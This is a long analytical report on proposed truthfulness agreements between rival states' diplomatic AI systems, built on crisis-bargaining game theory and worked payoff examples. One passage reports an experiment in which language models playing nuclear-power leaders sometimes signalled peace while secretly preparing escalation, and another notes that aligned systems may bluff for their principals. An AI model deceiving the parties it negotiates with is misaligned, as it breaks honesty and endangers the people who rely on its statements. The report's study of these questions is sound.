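# Agreements between states that their AI systems will not lie to each other

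## Why states bluff, and what an agreement on truthful AI would change

A truthfulness agreement is a proposed form of arms control. Rival states would promise each other that specified AI systems, those that advise on or conduct their diplomacy, will not state falsehoods to the other side. The case for it comes from the study of war. Governments in a dispute gain by exaggerating their strength and their readiness to fight. Their rivals know this and discount what they hear, so a true warning can sound like a bluff, and some wars start that way. If each side could believe what the other's systems told it, a few of those wars might not happen. No two states appear to have concluded such an agreement, and most of the thinking behind it comes from work on other subjects.

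### The puzzle of war

War destroys lives and wealth whoever wins. Two governments that foresee this could agree in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce, and avoid the losses. The political scientist James Fearon made the question of why they don't central to the study of war. His paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets aside leaders who act irrationally and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the losses, and asks why governments that judge the losses correctly might still fight.

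Fearon's example has two players dividing 100 dollars. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth this much to each side:

0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30

That figure is a state's war value, the least it will accept in a settlement. Any division that leaves both sides with more than 30 dollars is better for both than fighting, so in whole dollars the acceptable deals run from 31 and 69 to 69 and 31. The two war values add up to 60 dollars, which leaves 40 of the 100 to bargain over. That 40 is the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

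In general, if state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs of fighting are *c*A and *c*B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. This assumes that governments don't seek risk and that the prize can be divided. Fearon accepts that some prizes are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne in 1870, but thinks this rarely explains a war by itself, since states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain.

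### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent it

Suppose each side feels sure of winning. Each values war at 80 dollars, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Two rational governments with the same evidence ought to reach the same estimate, so their disagreement means that at least one of them knows something the other doesn't, such as how good its troops are or what an ally has promised. This private information can concern resolve as well as strength. Even when both sides agree on the odds, A may not know how heavily B's leaders weigh the costs of fighting, and A may find it worthwhile to demand a lot and accept some risk of war.

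In Fearon's model, A can't find out what B would fight for by asking. Suppose B can announce this without risking anything, and A then decides how much to take. If A took less after a tough announcement, B would make one whether or not it meant it. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand it would have made anyway, and the risk of war doesn't change. To be believed, B has to do something a less resolute state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation at home, but these moves can cause the war they were meant to prevent.

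Fearon takes his main illustration from July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that St. Petersburg would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had cabled the embassy in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had his own reasons to mislead. He hid how firmly Germany backed Austria and pretended to go along with a British plan for mediation, and the British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Berlin needed a stronger warning.

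A believable channel would have helped with the Russian warning, and a ban on falsehoods would have covered the chancellor's pretence. But he also avoided asking London directly what Britain would do, and the ban would not have covered that.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows a harder limit on what truthful AI could change. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Telling the Russians might have brought concessions, but they had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. Truthful statements remove only the first obstacle. A government that wants to protect a surprise will keep its AI systems silent, which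 a rule that only bans false statements allows.

### Commitment problems

Fearon's other main mechanism can lead to war even between states that hide nothing from each other. Suppose the states are dividing the same 100 dollars, but whichever attacks first has a 75 percent chance of winning. A first strike is then worth 75 − 20 = 55 dollars to either side, and no division gives both 55. Both would still prefer some peaceful split to a war, but under any split at least one side would do better by attacking first.

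Shifts of power produce a slower version of this problem, which Fearon considers more common. Suppose the two sides will divide the money next year, when A's chance of winning a war will have risen from 50 to 90 percent. War will then be worth 10 − 20 = −10 to B, so A can demand everything and B will give way. If B fights today, it can expect 50 − 20 = 30. A would promise a fair division to avoid that war, but nothing would make A keep that promise once it is stronger.

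Truthful statements do little here. A's leaders may sincerely intend to keep their word, and their AI system may report that intention accurately, but next year they will have strong reasons to change their minds. A rule could treat a broken promise as a falsehood. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, suggests something similar for dealings between people and firms, with an exception for large, unforeseeable events. Between states, the penalty would have to deter a government that had just become the stronger party, so the original problem would remain.

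So the agreement addresses the first mechanism and may indirectly help with the second. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages matter mostly because they shrink the range of workable settlements, and that private information may be harder to overcome when that range is small. Better information would still help in a crisis with both problems.

### A loyal system is not a truthful one

Handing diplomacy to AI leaves these incentives in place. Researchers call a system aligned when it pursues the goals of its principal, the person or government it speaks for. If a government wants to look more resolute than it is, a well-aligned negotiator will help it look that way. Evans and colleagues point out that a system can be perfectly aligned with a principal who wants to deceive other people. Better alignment may just make the system more capable of bluffing other governments.

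Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems could bluff without being told to. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to escalate, although they had not been instructed to deceive. The design invites this by letting players choose a misleading signal separately from their action, so the games are weak evidence of how often a system would lie in an ordinary negotiation.

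Payne also found that conflict sped up when both players had high credibility. That is a reason to doubt that an agreement on truthful AI would calm a crisis, but I would not generalize far from it, because no model in any game chose accommodation or withdrawal. If players never concede, a threat cannot lead to a settlement even when it is believed.

Evans and colleagues distinguish between two properties that a state could ask for in its rival's AI systems. An honest system asserts only what it believes, while a truthful one avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it believes.

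Suppose a rival asks a state's diplomatic AI system whether there are missiles near the border. The defence ministry has moved some there but kept the deployment out of the records the system can read, so the system answers that there are none. The answer is honest, because the system believes it, but it is false. A truthful system would say that the missiles are there or decline to answer.

The example shows why Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as the standard. An honesty rule rewards a government for keeping its system misinformed. Inspectors would also have to determine what the system believes, whereas under a truthfulness rule they would compare its statements with the facts. Since no system avoids every error, their working test covers only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. A system that passes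 may still stay silent or mislead with true statements.

### The bargain, and where the idea comes from

If only one state gave up bluffing, its rival would gain an advantage. The truthful state's AI systems would have to admit weakness or fall conspicuously silent, while the rival's could go on exaggerating. An agreement on truthful AI therefore resembles arms control, in which each party gives up a useful instrument on condition that the other does too. But it would be harder to verify than a limit on missile launchers, because a false claim about resolve leaves no physical evidence for inspectors to check.

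Nobody asks ambassadors to meet this standard, but Evans and colleagues give several reasons for holding AI to a higher standard than people, and those reasons apply fairly well to diplomacy. Examiners can test a system before anyone uses it, and its operators can record everything it says. Developers might even build systems that cannot lie even when their principal tells them to, a guarantee no foreign ministry can give about an envoy. Human diplomats could still bluff under the agreement, but a rival with a more reliable source would have less reason to listen to them.

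*Truthful AI* is mostly about consumers, companies and voters, but it includes the economic version of Fearon's problem. The owner of a good used car may fail to sell it at a fair price because the buyer cannot tell it from a bad one. A truthful AI system could tell the buyer what the seller knows. A resolute state in a crisis is in much the same position as the seller, because its rival cannot tell it from a state that is bluffing.

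Evans and colleagues also remark that powerful actors who would rather leave their own systems unrestricted might accept high standards "in order to have their political opponents likewise bound". This reasoning extends easily to rival governments, but the paper does not apply it to states.

The closest thing to an explicit proposal is a few sentences in Rohan Selva-Radov's essay *Automatic Diplomatic* (2023). The essay builds on Cicero, a Meta program that reached human level at the negotiation board game Diplomacy while staying largely honest with other players. Its developers achieved this by penalising the program when its actions departed from its stated intentions. Selva-Radov suggests that states could agree on a similar honesty mechanism under an international agency, which would regularly inspect the algorithms, perhaps using zero-knowledge proofs (a cryptographic way to prove a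 claim without revealing the underlying data). The states' systems could then serve as a hotline for information that both sides trust. The essay doesn't specify what would count as a lie or what would happen to a state that cheated.

DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* offers a small piece of evidence on that last point, from the same game. Agents gained far less from breaking agreements when other agents punished them for it.

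*Automatic Diplomatic* also contains a good objection to making states easier to predict. The United States has long kept its commitment to defend Taiwan vague, and the doubt helps to deter an attack. If AI let China predict the American response accurately, China could attack when it expected a weak one. A rule against falsehoods permits vagueness, so it would not directly end this policy. But it would make the policy harder to sustain if Chinese systems asked precise questions and drew conclusions from which ones American systems didn't answer.

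Other writers have worked on neighbouring ideas:

- *Treaty-Following AI* proposes state agents that obey their principal except where an order would breach a designated treaty. A truthfulness agreement could be one such treaty, although the article largely leaves aside AI systems that negotiate.
- *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how countries might show each other that their AI systems have certain properties, and reports that the technical problems of doing so remain open.
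- *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) expects that AI agents may replace humans in some diplomacy, and asks what could stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

No government appears to have put forward a truthfulness agreement in public. One may of course have discussed it in private.

### What governments do with AI now

Selva-Radov sorts diplomatic AI into five levels, from a "co-pilot" that drafts letters and suggests strategy to full automation, including declarations of war. In 2023 the only publicly known uses were at the lowest level; IBM's Watson, for instance, had assisted trade negotiators. In February 2026 Payne wrote that defence ministries, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries around the world were exploring AI to support human judgement in crises, for tasks such as finding patterns in intelligence and planning for contingencies. Companies sell AI for such uses;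 *Treaty-Following AI* mentions Defense Llama, a model that Scale AI has marketed partly by saying that its training data include the norms of international humanitarian law.

These are mostly tools that help officials decide what to think and say, and the officials still speak for the state themselves. An agreement limited to machines that speak for a state would therefore govern little at first.

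Talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have at least put AI on the diplomatic agenda. The R Street Institute's commentary on the talks, *AI Dialogue with China*, favours channels for managing crises but opposes enforceable limits on AI, arguing that rivals would use American restraint to catch up. A truthfulness agreement would make a crisis channel more useful and leave each side free to build systems as capable as it likes, but it would still be a binding limit on how states use those systems.

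## Calculating what each state gains or loses by telling the truth

Before agreeing that its AI systems will not lie, a government would want to know what it would lose by being truthful and what it would gain from its rival's truthfulness. The example below is this report's own and uses invented numbers. It follows standard models of crisis bargaining, in which two sides negotiate over a dispute and either can go to war instead of settling.

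### One dispute and one final offer

Two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. One state, the demander, makes a final offer, and the other, the receiver, accepts it or fights. War costs the demander 10, so its war value, meaning the payoff it expects from fighting, is 50 − 10 = 40. The receiver is either resolute, with the same cost and war value as the demander, or irresolute, with a cost of 30 and a war value of 20. Only the receiver knows which type it is.

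The demander has two offers worth considering. If it offers 40, either kind of receiver accepts and the demander keeps 60. If it offers 20, an irresolute receiver accepts and the demander keeps 80, but a resolute receiver fights, which leaves the demander with its war value of 40. (A receiver offered exactly its war value has no reason to prefer peace. The example has it accept, and a real demander would add a little to make sure.)

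The choice depends on how likely the receiver is to be irresolute. In half of all crises, called type 1, that probability is 0.6. In the other half, type 2, it is 0.4. Both sides know which type of crisis they are in, perhaps from the history of the dispute. The low offer is then worth this much to the demander:

Type 1: 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64

Type 2: 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56

The safe offer is worth 60 in both type 1 and type 2. So the demander gambles in type 1, where 40 percent of crises end in war, and makes the safe offer in type 2, where none do. The break-even probability is one half. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (Leventoğlu and Tarar 2008) studies a receiver with two possible costs and derives a formula for the break-even point when that receiver is impatient. With the example's numbers, the formula also gives (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5.

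Asking the receiver whether it is resolute doesn't help the demander, because both kinds of receiver would say yes. Now suppose the receiver's AI system always answers truthfully and the demander believes it. The demander offers 40 to a resolute receiver and 20 to an irresolute one, and nobody fights.

| | Demander's average | Receiver's average | Crises ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, no credible statements | 64 | 28 | 40% |
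| Type 2, no credible statements | 60 | 40 | 0% |
| Both types together | 62 | 34 | 20% |
| Type 1, truthful receiver | 72 | 28 | 0% |
| Type 2, truthful receiver | 68 | 32 | 0% |
| Both types together | 70 | 30 | 0% |

In type 1, telling the truth leaves the receiver no better or worse off. A resolute receiver used to fight a war worth 40 to it and now gets a settlement worth 40. Each avoided war saves the two sides' combined costs of 20, and the demander keeps all of it. In type 2, there was no war to avoid. The demander had been cautious and given irresolute receivers 40 when they would have settled for 20, so they lose the extra 20 when they tell the truth. They are 40 percent of receivers in type 2, so the average loss is 8.

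### Why neither state would go first

Suppose each state is the demander in half of its crises and the receiver in the other half. Each then averages (62 + 34) / 2 = 48 per crisis if neither is truthful, and (70 + 30) / 2 = 50 if both are.

If only one state is truthful, it gets the worst result in both roles. It averages 62 as demander, because its rival's claims are uninformative, and 30 as receiver, because its own claims reveal its true position. Its overall average is (62 + 30) / 2 = 46, while its rival's is (70 + 34) / 2 = 52.

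| Average per crisis (A, B) and share of crises ending in war | B truthful | B not truthful |
|---|---|---|
| A truthful | 50, 50; no wars | 46, 52; 10% |
| A not truthful | 52, 46; 10% | 48, 48; 20% |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by keeping the freedom to bluff, and the same is true for B. But if both keep it, they get 48 each, when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. A state that tells the truth lowers its own payoff by 2 and raises its rival's by 4, so neither would do it without getting the same in return, but both gain if both do it.

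One truthful state is enough to halve the number of wars. A government that cared about peace for its own sake might therefore tell the truth even if its rival didn't. It would give up 2 per crisis to prevent a war in one crisis out of ten, so it would give up 20, a fifth of the prize, for each war avoided. Accepting that loss wouldn't be absurd, but the government would have trouble defending it at home while the rival kept bluffing.

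### How often demanders gamble

The even split between the two types of crisis was arbitrary. Let *s* be the share of crises that are type 1, the ones in which demanders gamble. A truthful receiver improves the demander's position by 8 in either type, and since each state is the demander half the time, one state's truthfulness is worth 4 to its rival whatever *s* is. The truthful state itself loses nothing in type 1 and 8 in type 2, again in half of its crises, so it pays 4(1 − *s*). That is also the temptation to stay out while the rival is truthful. If both states are truthful, each gains:

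4 − 4(1 − *s*) = 4*s*

When *s* is 0.9, each state gains 3.6 from the agreement and 0.4 by staying out of it. When *s* is 0.1, each gains 0.4 from the agreement and 3.6 by staying out. When *s* is zero, demanders never gamble and no wars happen. Truth then only moves value from receivers to demanders, so the agreement makes neither state better off on average. At the other extreme, where every crisis is type 1, the dilemma disappears because the receiver loses nothing from truth. With equal roles, the problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma at every value of *s* in between, mild when gambling is common and more severe as it becomes rarer.

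More destructive wars lower *s*. If every cost in the example rises by 20, war costs the demander 30 and the receiver 30 or 50. The safe offer then leaves the demander 80, while the low offer leaves it 100 if the receiver accepts and a war worth 20 if the receiver refuses. The low offer is therefore better only if the probability that the receiver is irresolute is above 0.75. Demanders now make the safe offer in both types of crisis, and the mutual gain falls to zero. If war would be catastrophic for both sides, an agreement may prevent fewer wars than a government hoped, because fear of war was already preventing most of them, though each war it did prevent would matter more.

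The example probably makes playing safe look easier than it is, because with only two kinds of receiver, the demander can make an offer that both accept without giving up much. Fearon analyses the same final-offer game with a continuous range of possible costs, and proves that the demander's best demand always carries some risk of war if its own cost of fighting is low enough. Suppose the receiver's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, while the demander's stays at 10. The best demand is then 60, and the third of receivers with costs below 10 fight. By the same calculation as before, each state gains 2.5 from mutual truthfulness and about 3.3 from staying out. The dilemma remains, and truthfulness now reduces the risk of war in every crisis.

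### States that are usually on one side

The calculation so far assumes that each state plays both roles equally often. Under the agreement, the average for a state that was always the receiver would fall from 34 to 30, while the average for one that was always the demander would rise from 62 to 70. The receiver would have no reason to sign unless the demander compensated it. The demander could do so and still benefit, because it gains twice what the receiver loses.

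Between these extremes, a state that is the demander in a share *r* of its crises gains 8*r* and loses 4(1 − *r*), so it comes out ahead if *r* is above one third. The same condition applies to its rival, so with the original mix of crises, both states benefit only if each is the demander in one third to two thirds of them. Outside that range the problem is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because one state does better when neither is truthful than when both are.

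A government may find it hard to say whether it is usually the demander or the receiver. In Fearon's version, the demander is a state that seizes something and leaves its rival to accept the loss or fight, so the receiver is the state defending the existing order. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's version, the demander is a satisfied state that makes an offer to buy off a dissatisfied one threatening war. It is more useful to ask which state sets the terms and which needs to be believed, and a state might do both at different stages of a single crisis.

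### When bargaining continues after a refusal

Most real negotiations involve more than one offer. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, which Leventoğlu and Tarar use as an example, Germany's foreign minister first demanded all of the French Congo in return for accepting a French protectorate over Morocco. After several rounds of bargaining, Germany settled for considerably less without a war.

Repeated bargaining can remove the problem altogether. In the textbook procedure, two patient states alternate offers, and both lose from delay. With the example's numbers, they divide the prize almost equally, at about 50 each. That is more than every war value in the example, so neither state fights, resolve doesn't affect the outcome, and a truthful system would add nothing useful.

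A demander would rather make a final offer than bargain that way, though. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, prove that a state that can choose the bargaining procedure can do no better than a final offer when its rival has private information. They also show that a wide range of more complicated procedures have the same outcome as some final offer. Every receiver that settles must get the same terms, because otherwise those with worse terms would imitate those with better ones. Receivers for whom those terms aren't enough go to war.

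If receivers expected a demander to raise its offer after a refusal, all of them would refuse the first offer. The demander would then learn nothing from the refusal and would face the same gamble as before, having lost some time.

Leventoğlu and Tarar reach a more hopeful result. In their model, both states keep benefiting from their existing shares while they negotiate, and either can start a war at any point. If the receiver is patient enough, the model has equilibria (patterns of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing) in which even a resolute receiver answers a low offer with a counteroffer, and war never happens. Fey and Kenkel attribute the disagreement to delay, which wastes part of the prize in their model but not in Leventoğlu and Tarar's. Warlike equilibria still exist when the receiver is patient. Leventoğlu and Tarar think the peaceful ones are more plausible, but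 this is a judgement about how real states would behave.

Private information may cause wars mostly when it is combined with impatience. A state may be impatient because its leader expects to lose office soon, the other side is mobilising, or messages travel slowly. AI systems that can answer a proposal within minutes might reduce the problem of slow messages without any promise to be truthful, so that benefit should not be counted as a gain from an agreement.

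Fey and Kenkel also compared 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. War broke out in 8 of the 62 that involved an ultimatum (13 percent) and in 49 of the 344 that didn't (14 percent). They read this as support for their theory that the form of bargaining doesn't predict war because states choose whichever procedure suits them best. With only eight wars in the smaller group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference, as they more or less concede. Still, crises without ultimatums were not noticeably more peaceful, which is some reason not to dismiss the final-offer model as a special case.

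What each state gains or loses by telling the truth also depends on how the two sides share the savings from peace. In the example, the demander takes all of them. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that when both sides benefit from avoiding war, a state can show resolve by asking for more, often without raising the risk of conflict. Where diplomacy works this way, it already conveys some of the information a truthful system would supply.

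### Declining to answer

So far the truthful receiver has always answered. Evans and colleagues propose a standard that lets a system stay silent, and allowing silence changes the result in the example a great deal.

In type 1, a silent receiver gets the low offer of 20. A resolute receiver can have its system say that it is resolute, and if the demander then offers even slightly more than the 40 it needs, the receiver does better than it would by fighting. An irresolute receiver says nothing and gets 20, as it would have anyway. There are no longer any wars. In type 2, a silent receiver gets the safe offer of 40, so a resolute receiver has no need to speak, and an irresolute one can also stay silent and keep the extra 20.

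With these numbers, a receiver loses nothing by being truthful, since it averages 34 whether or not it can bluff. The demander's average rises from 62 to 66 when the receiver is truthful. If both states are truthful, each still gets 50. If only one is truthful, it now gets 48, no less than if neither were, and its rival gets 50, no more than if both were. Neither state gains by staying out of the agreement, so they no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

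The outcome in type 2 depends on how demanders interpret silence. If they treat it as an admission of weakness and offer 20, resolute receivers speak up to avoid a war and only irresolute ones stay silent, which confirms the demanders' interpretation. The payoffs are then the same as in the original table, as if the system had been forced to answer. Both patterns are stable once established, but demanders have an interest in establishing the second, which is worth 8 to them in every type 2 crisis.

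Silence is harder to interpret if resolute states also have reasons for it. Fearon mentions, for example, that a government may hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor or spoiling a first strike. This helps irresolute states stay silent without being found out. But it also means that some resolute states would not give true warnings, so some of the type 1 wars would still occur.

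### How much belief is enough

When a receiver says it is resolute, the demander does best to make the safe offer unless more than half of the receivers who say this are bluffing. In type 1, 40 of every 100 receivers are resolute, so the demander will accept the claim as long as it thinks that no more than 40 of the other 60 could pass themselves off as resolute. Even an agreement that let many bluffs through would therefore stop the wars in the example.

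This tolerance for undetected lies shrinks quickly when few states are resolved to fight. If 90 of every 100 states receiving a demand were irresolute, the demander would believe a claim of resolve only if at most 10 of those 90 could make it without being caught. A state's warning that it will fight is hardest to believe when nobody expects it to, which is also when a demander is most inclined to gamble.

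A demander will believe an admission of weakness even from a system it distrusts, because a receiver has nothing to gain by pretending to be irresolute. If demanders believe these admissions but discount claims of resolve, a truthful state still loses 8 in every type 2 crisis and prevents no wars in type 1. An agreement that is trusted too little could therefore leave its members worse off than having no agreement.

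### When the secret is military strength

So far the receiver's secret has been its cost of fighting, but it could equally be how well its army would perform. Suppose war costs each side 10, and the receiver is either strong, with a 60 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance. If "strong" replaces "resolute", "weak" replaces "irresolute", and the probabilities for the two types of crisis stay the same, demanders again gamble in type 1 and play safe in type 2. The payoffs for two equally placed states are again 48, 50, 46 and 52.

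So the dilemma doesn't depend on which kind of secret the receiver has, as long as revealing it doesn't change the receiver's chance of winning a war. Revealing a military secret often does. Suppose the strong receiver's advantage comes from a weapon or plan that the demander could counter if it knew about it, so that disclosure cuts the receiver's chance of winning from 60 to 50 percent. Mutual truthfulness is still worth 2 to each state, but a state that is truthful alone now falls to 43.5 while its rival rises to 54.5. The temptation to stay out grows from 2 to 4.5, although the agreement still prevents the same number of wars.

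A right to silence also works differently here, because a resolute state wants its rival to know that it is resolute, while a strong state with a fragile advantage would rather keep quiet and fight if it has to. Disclosure would leave the strong state with a settlement worth 40, and a war with the secret intact is worth 50. The type 1 wars would then continue even if every system kept to the rule. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that states also have reasons to keep each other guessing about their military capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. An agreement that compelled answers would require them to give up uncertainty they had deliberately created.

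*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2011) gives the 1973 Arab-Israeli war as a case of this kind. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but they didn't know how effectively its forces would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts. An Israeli system that truthfully described those forces might have deterred the attack or helped the attackers plan it.

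However, states also have more reason to want truthful statements in such cases. Fey and Ramsay show that when the secret is about strength and war would do little harm to either state, no procedure that lets states reject a settlement can guarantee peace while the secret lasts. This is because the receiver's strength, unlike its resolve, affects what war is worth to the demander as well as to the receiver.

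Telling part of the truth can reduce the risk of war on average but raise it in a particular crisis. A system might, for example, accurately report the number of a country's tanks but decline to discuss how well the crews are trained. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) examines a demander that at first considers every chance of victory equally likely, then receives one piece of good or bad news that is informative but unreliable, like the result of a skirmish. If the two sides' costs of war add up to 20 percent of the prize, as they do here, the risk of war under Fey's formulas is 80 percent without any news. Good news reduces it to about 67 percent, but bad news raises it to 84 percent, because the demander offers more but not enough to offset the greater likelihood that its opponent is strong. Good and bad news are equally likely in this model, so the average risk falls to about 76 percent.

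The balance of power affects how much uncertainty there is to remove. The example assumes even odds of winning, but when the secret is about costs, other odds would give the same gains. They would change what each side expects from war but not when a gamble is worthwhile, unless the receiver is so weak that it would accept getting nothing. However, *Information, Power, and War* (Reed 2003) finds that gaps in information are widest when states are close to equal in power, which makes conflict more likely. Rivals of similar strength would therefore have the most to learn from truthful systems. They might also find it easier to agree, if equal strength means that each expects to make demands about as often as it receives them.

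Fearon argues that if an opponent's strength were often the main uncertainty, leaders who met unexpected firmness in a crisis should have concluded that they were less likely to win a war. He knew of no clear case in which they did, but leaders very commonly revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. This suggests that the version of the example about resolve is more realistic, and a state can usually reveal its resolve without showing its rival how to defeat it.

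## Judging how many wars truthful statements could prevent

Mutual truthfulness prevented every war in the worked example, but only because every war there began with a gamble about private information. Real wars also have other causes, and a government considering an agreement would want to know how many wars would still happen under it. Nobody seems to have estimated this. The evidence is indirect and comes from a history of leaders' lies, attempts to sort wars by cause, models of arms races, and games in which language models play national leaders.

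### How much lying there is to remove

In *Why Leaders Lie*, the political scientist Mearsheimer recalls that he expected to find governments lying to each other all the time, but had to work hard to find cases. His chapter on such lies includes almost all the cases he found. He had particular difficulty documenting bluffs in bargaining, which a truthfulness agreement would mainly target, and bluffs that worked may have left no evidence. He did not test his claims systematically, so he gives no rate of lying.

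His fairly broad definition of a lie covers any statement that the speaker knows or suspects to be false and hopes others will believe, as well as true facts arranged to imply something the speaker knows is untrue. The standard that Evans and colleagues propose would permit some of what he counts as lying. His definition excludes concealment and spin, which he considers pervasive. An agreement limited to falsehoods would also permit them.

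The Christian Science Monitor's review of John Mearsheimer's *Why Leaders Lie* gives his explanation for why governments rarely lie to each other. They judge their rivals by military capabilities rather than by what they say, so lies are unlikely to work. This fits Fearon's theory quite well. If nobody believes claims of resolve, there is little point in making a false one, and a true one has no effect either. An agreement would be useful because it would remove this disbelief, which can't be measured by counting lies.

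The invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows the difference. Saddam Hussein truthfully said several times that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but the United States invaded anyway. The Duelfer Report, written by the team that searched for the weapons after the invasion, says that he had bluffed about having them to deter Iran. Mearsheimer replies that the report offers no evidence of a bluff. If he is right, Iraq told no lie about these weapons that an agreement could have prohibited, but a trusted Iraqi AI system might have made the denials believable.

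Even that might not have prevented the war. Mearsheimer also says that American officials claimed to be open to a peaceful solution when they had already decided to invade. A truthful American system could not have repeated that claim, but the United States would still have been set on invading.

Some lies between states do harm without leading to war. According to a synopsis of the book at the bookseller Powell's, Nikita Khrushchev's lie about the size of the Soviet missile force set off an American build-up, and Dwight Eisenhower's lie about spy flights ruined a planned summit in 1960. A count of wars prevented would leave out the benefit of an agreement that stopped lies like these.

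Mearsheimer thinks leaders lie more often to their own citizens than to rival states, and that the lies to citizens are more dangerous. An agreement about statements to the other side might not cover them. The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer objects that the two kinds of lie are hard to separate, because governments now communicate with each other largely through the mass media. If so, Mearsheimer may have counted some lies between states as domestic.

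### How many wars come from private information

There appears to be no published count of how many wars came from private information and how many from commitment problems. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) notes that most formal analyses of war have focused on information, but that focus reflects theorists' interests and doesn't show how often private information caused wars.

It would be hard to count the wars that truthful statements could prevent. As *War Is in the Error Term* points out, uncertain states sometimes fight and sometimes stay at peace, so finding uncertainty before a war doesn't show that it caused the war. In *Rationalist Causes of War*, Quek (2013) examined the decisions behind three wars and compared all the international wars fought in East Asia in the twentieth century. He concluded that this history supported the commitment explanation, but he did not use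 it to test the private-information explanation, because leaders in every crisis have secrets and no researcher can know all of them.

In Quek's laboratory experiments, subjects played bargaining games that could end in war, and Quek controlled what each of them knew. Commitment problems strongly increased conflict, while private information had no significant effect. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), a later article on this work, limits the finding about private information to situations in which power was shifting. Private information may matter more between states whose relative strength is stable, as in the worked example.

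Historians' labels don't settle the matter either, because historians can label the same war differently. Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War to illustrate private information as a cause of war, while Shirkey, in *Which Wars Spread?*, attributes it to commitment problems. Both could be right, since a government may fear a rival's growth and also misjudge its present strength. A count that allowed only one cause per war would omit one of these causes.

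Shirkey's statistical test uses a standard dataset of interstate wars and treats a shift in two states' relative material capabilities before a war as a sign of a commitment problem. The measure is rough, because states whose relative strength is changing also have more to disagree about. Shirkey finds that wars with such shifts are more likely to draw in other countries, and cites several studies that found wars caused by commitment problems to be longer and deadlier. A state that fights to stop a rival's rise has to cripple it or overthrow its government, which takes more fighting than winning a better settlement. So even if private information caused half of all wars, truthful statements would probably address less than half of the deaths.

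Even where private information is the cause of a war, a truthful statement can prevent it only if the rival acts on what it hears. Quek's experiments give some reason to doubt that it will. Players with high resolve were much more likely to pay to make a threat, as theory predicts, but the people who received these threats did not clearly find them more credible than free ones. In a related survey, 425 Americans read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Whether its mobilisation had been expensive made no significant difference to how credible they found the threat. But 81 to 83 percent believed the threat if fighting would be very costly for that country, compared with 95 to 96 percent if it would not.

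These respondents seem to have judged the threat mainly by whether the country would want to carry it out. Officials might treat a truthful AI system the same way, listening to it but relying on their own view of the speaker's interests. But officials have far more information than survey respondents, and more reason to think about how reliable a source is.

A planner can still estimate the number from guesses. Suppose that private information is essential to 40 out of 100 future wars, that the state with the secret would be willing to reveal it in half of those 40, and that the rival would believe the statement and change course in half of the cases where it was revealed. The agreement would then prevent 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 wars. If each of the three guesses is double the true value, it would prevent 20 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about one. The planner would also have to subtract any wars that truthful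 statements caused.

### When the truth invites an attack

A state about to become much stronger may be safer if its rival doesn't know it. In the earlier example of a shift in power, A can demand all 100 dollars next year, and B can expect 30 from fighting today, after costs of 20. Suppose that only A knows whether the shift will happen, and that if it doesn't, they will split the money equally.

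If B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A will pull ahead, waiting is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, so B waits. If B thinks the chance is 50 percent, waiting is worth only 25, so B attacks. The break-even point is 40 percent. A truthful answer from A's system makes B certain whether A will pull ahead, and B then attacks whenever the answer is yes.

| B's suspicion that A will pull ahead | Risk of war if B can't believe A | Risk of war if A answers truthfully |
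|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

Truthful statements about a government's future strength can therefore prevent a war if its rival overestimates that strength, but can cause one if the rival underestimates it. A government could use this as a rough test of whether it should want a believable channel.

Keeping quiet protects A only if silence is common. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is about to pull ahead, and every state that isn't about to pull ahead says so. A's silence then tells B that A is about to pull ahead, and B attacks. For B to keep waiting, at least three in eight of the states with nothing to hide must also decline to answer. States that wanted this protection would have to decline routinely, starting before they had anything to hide.

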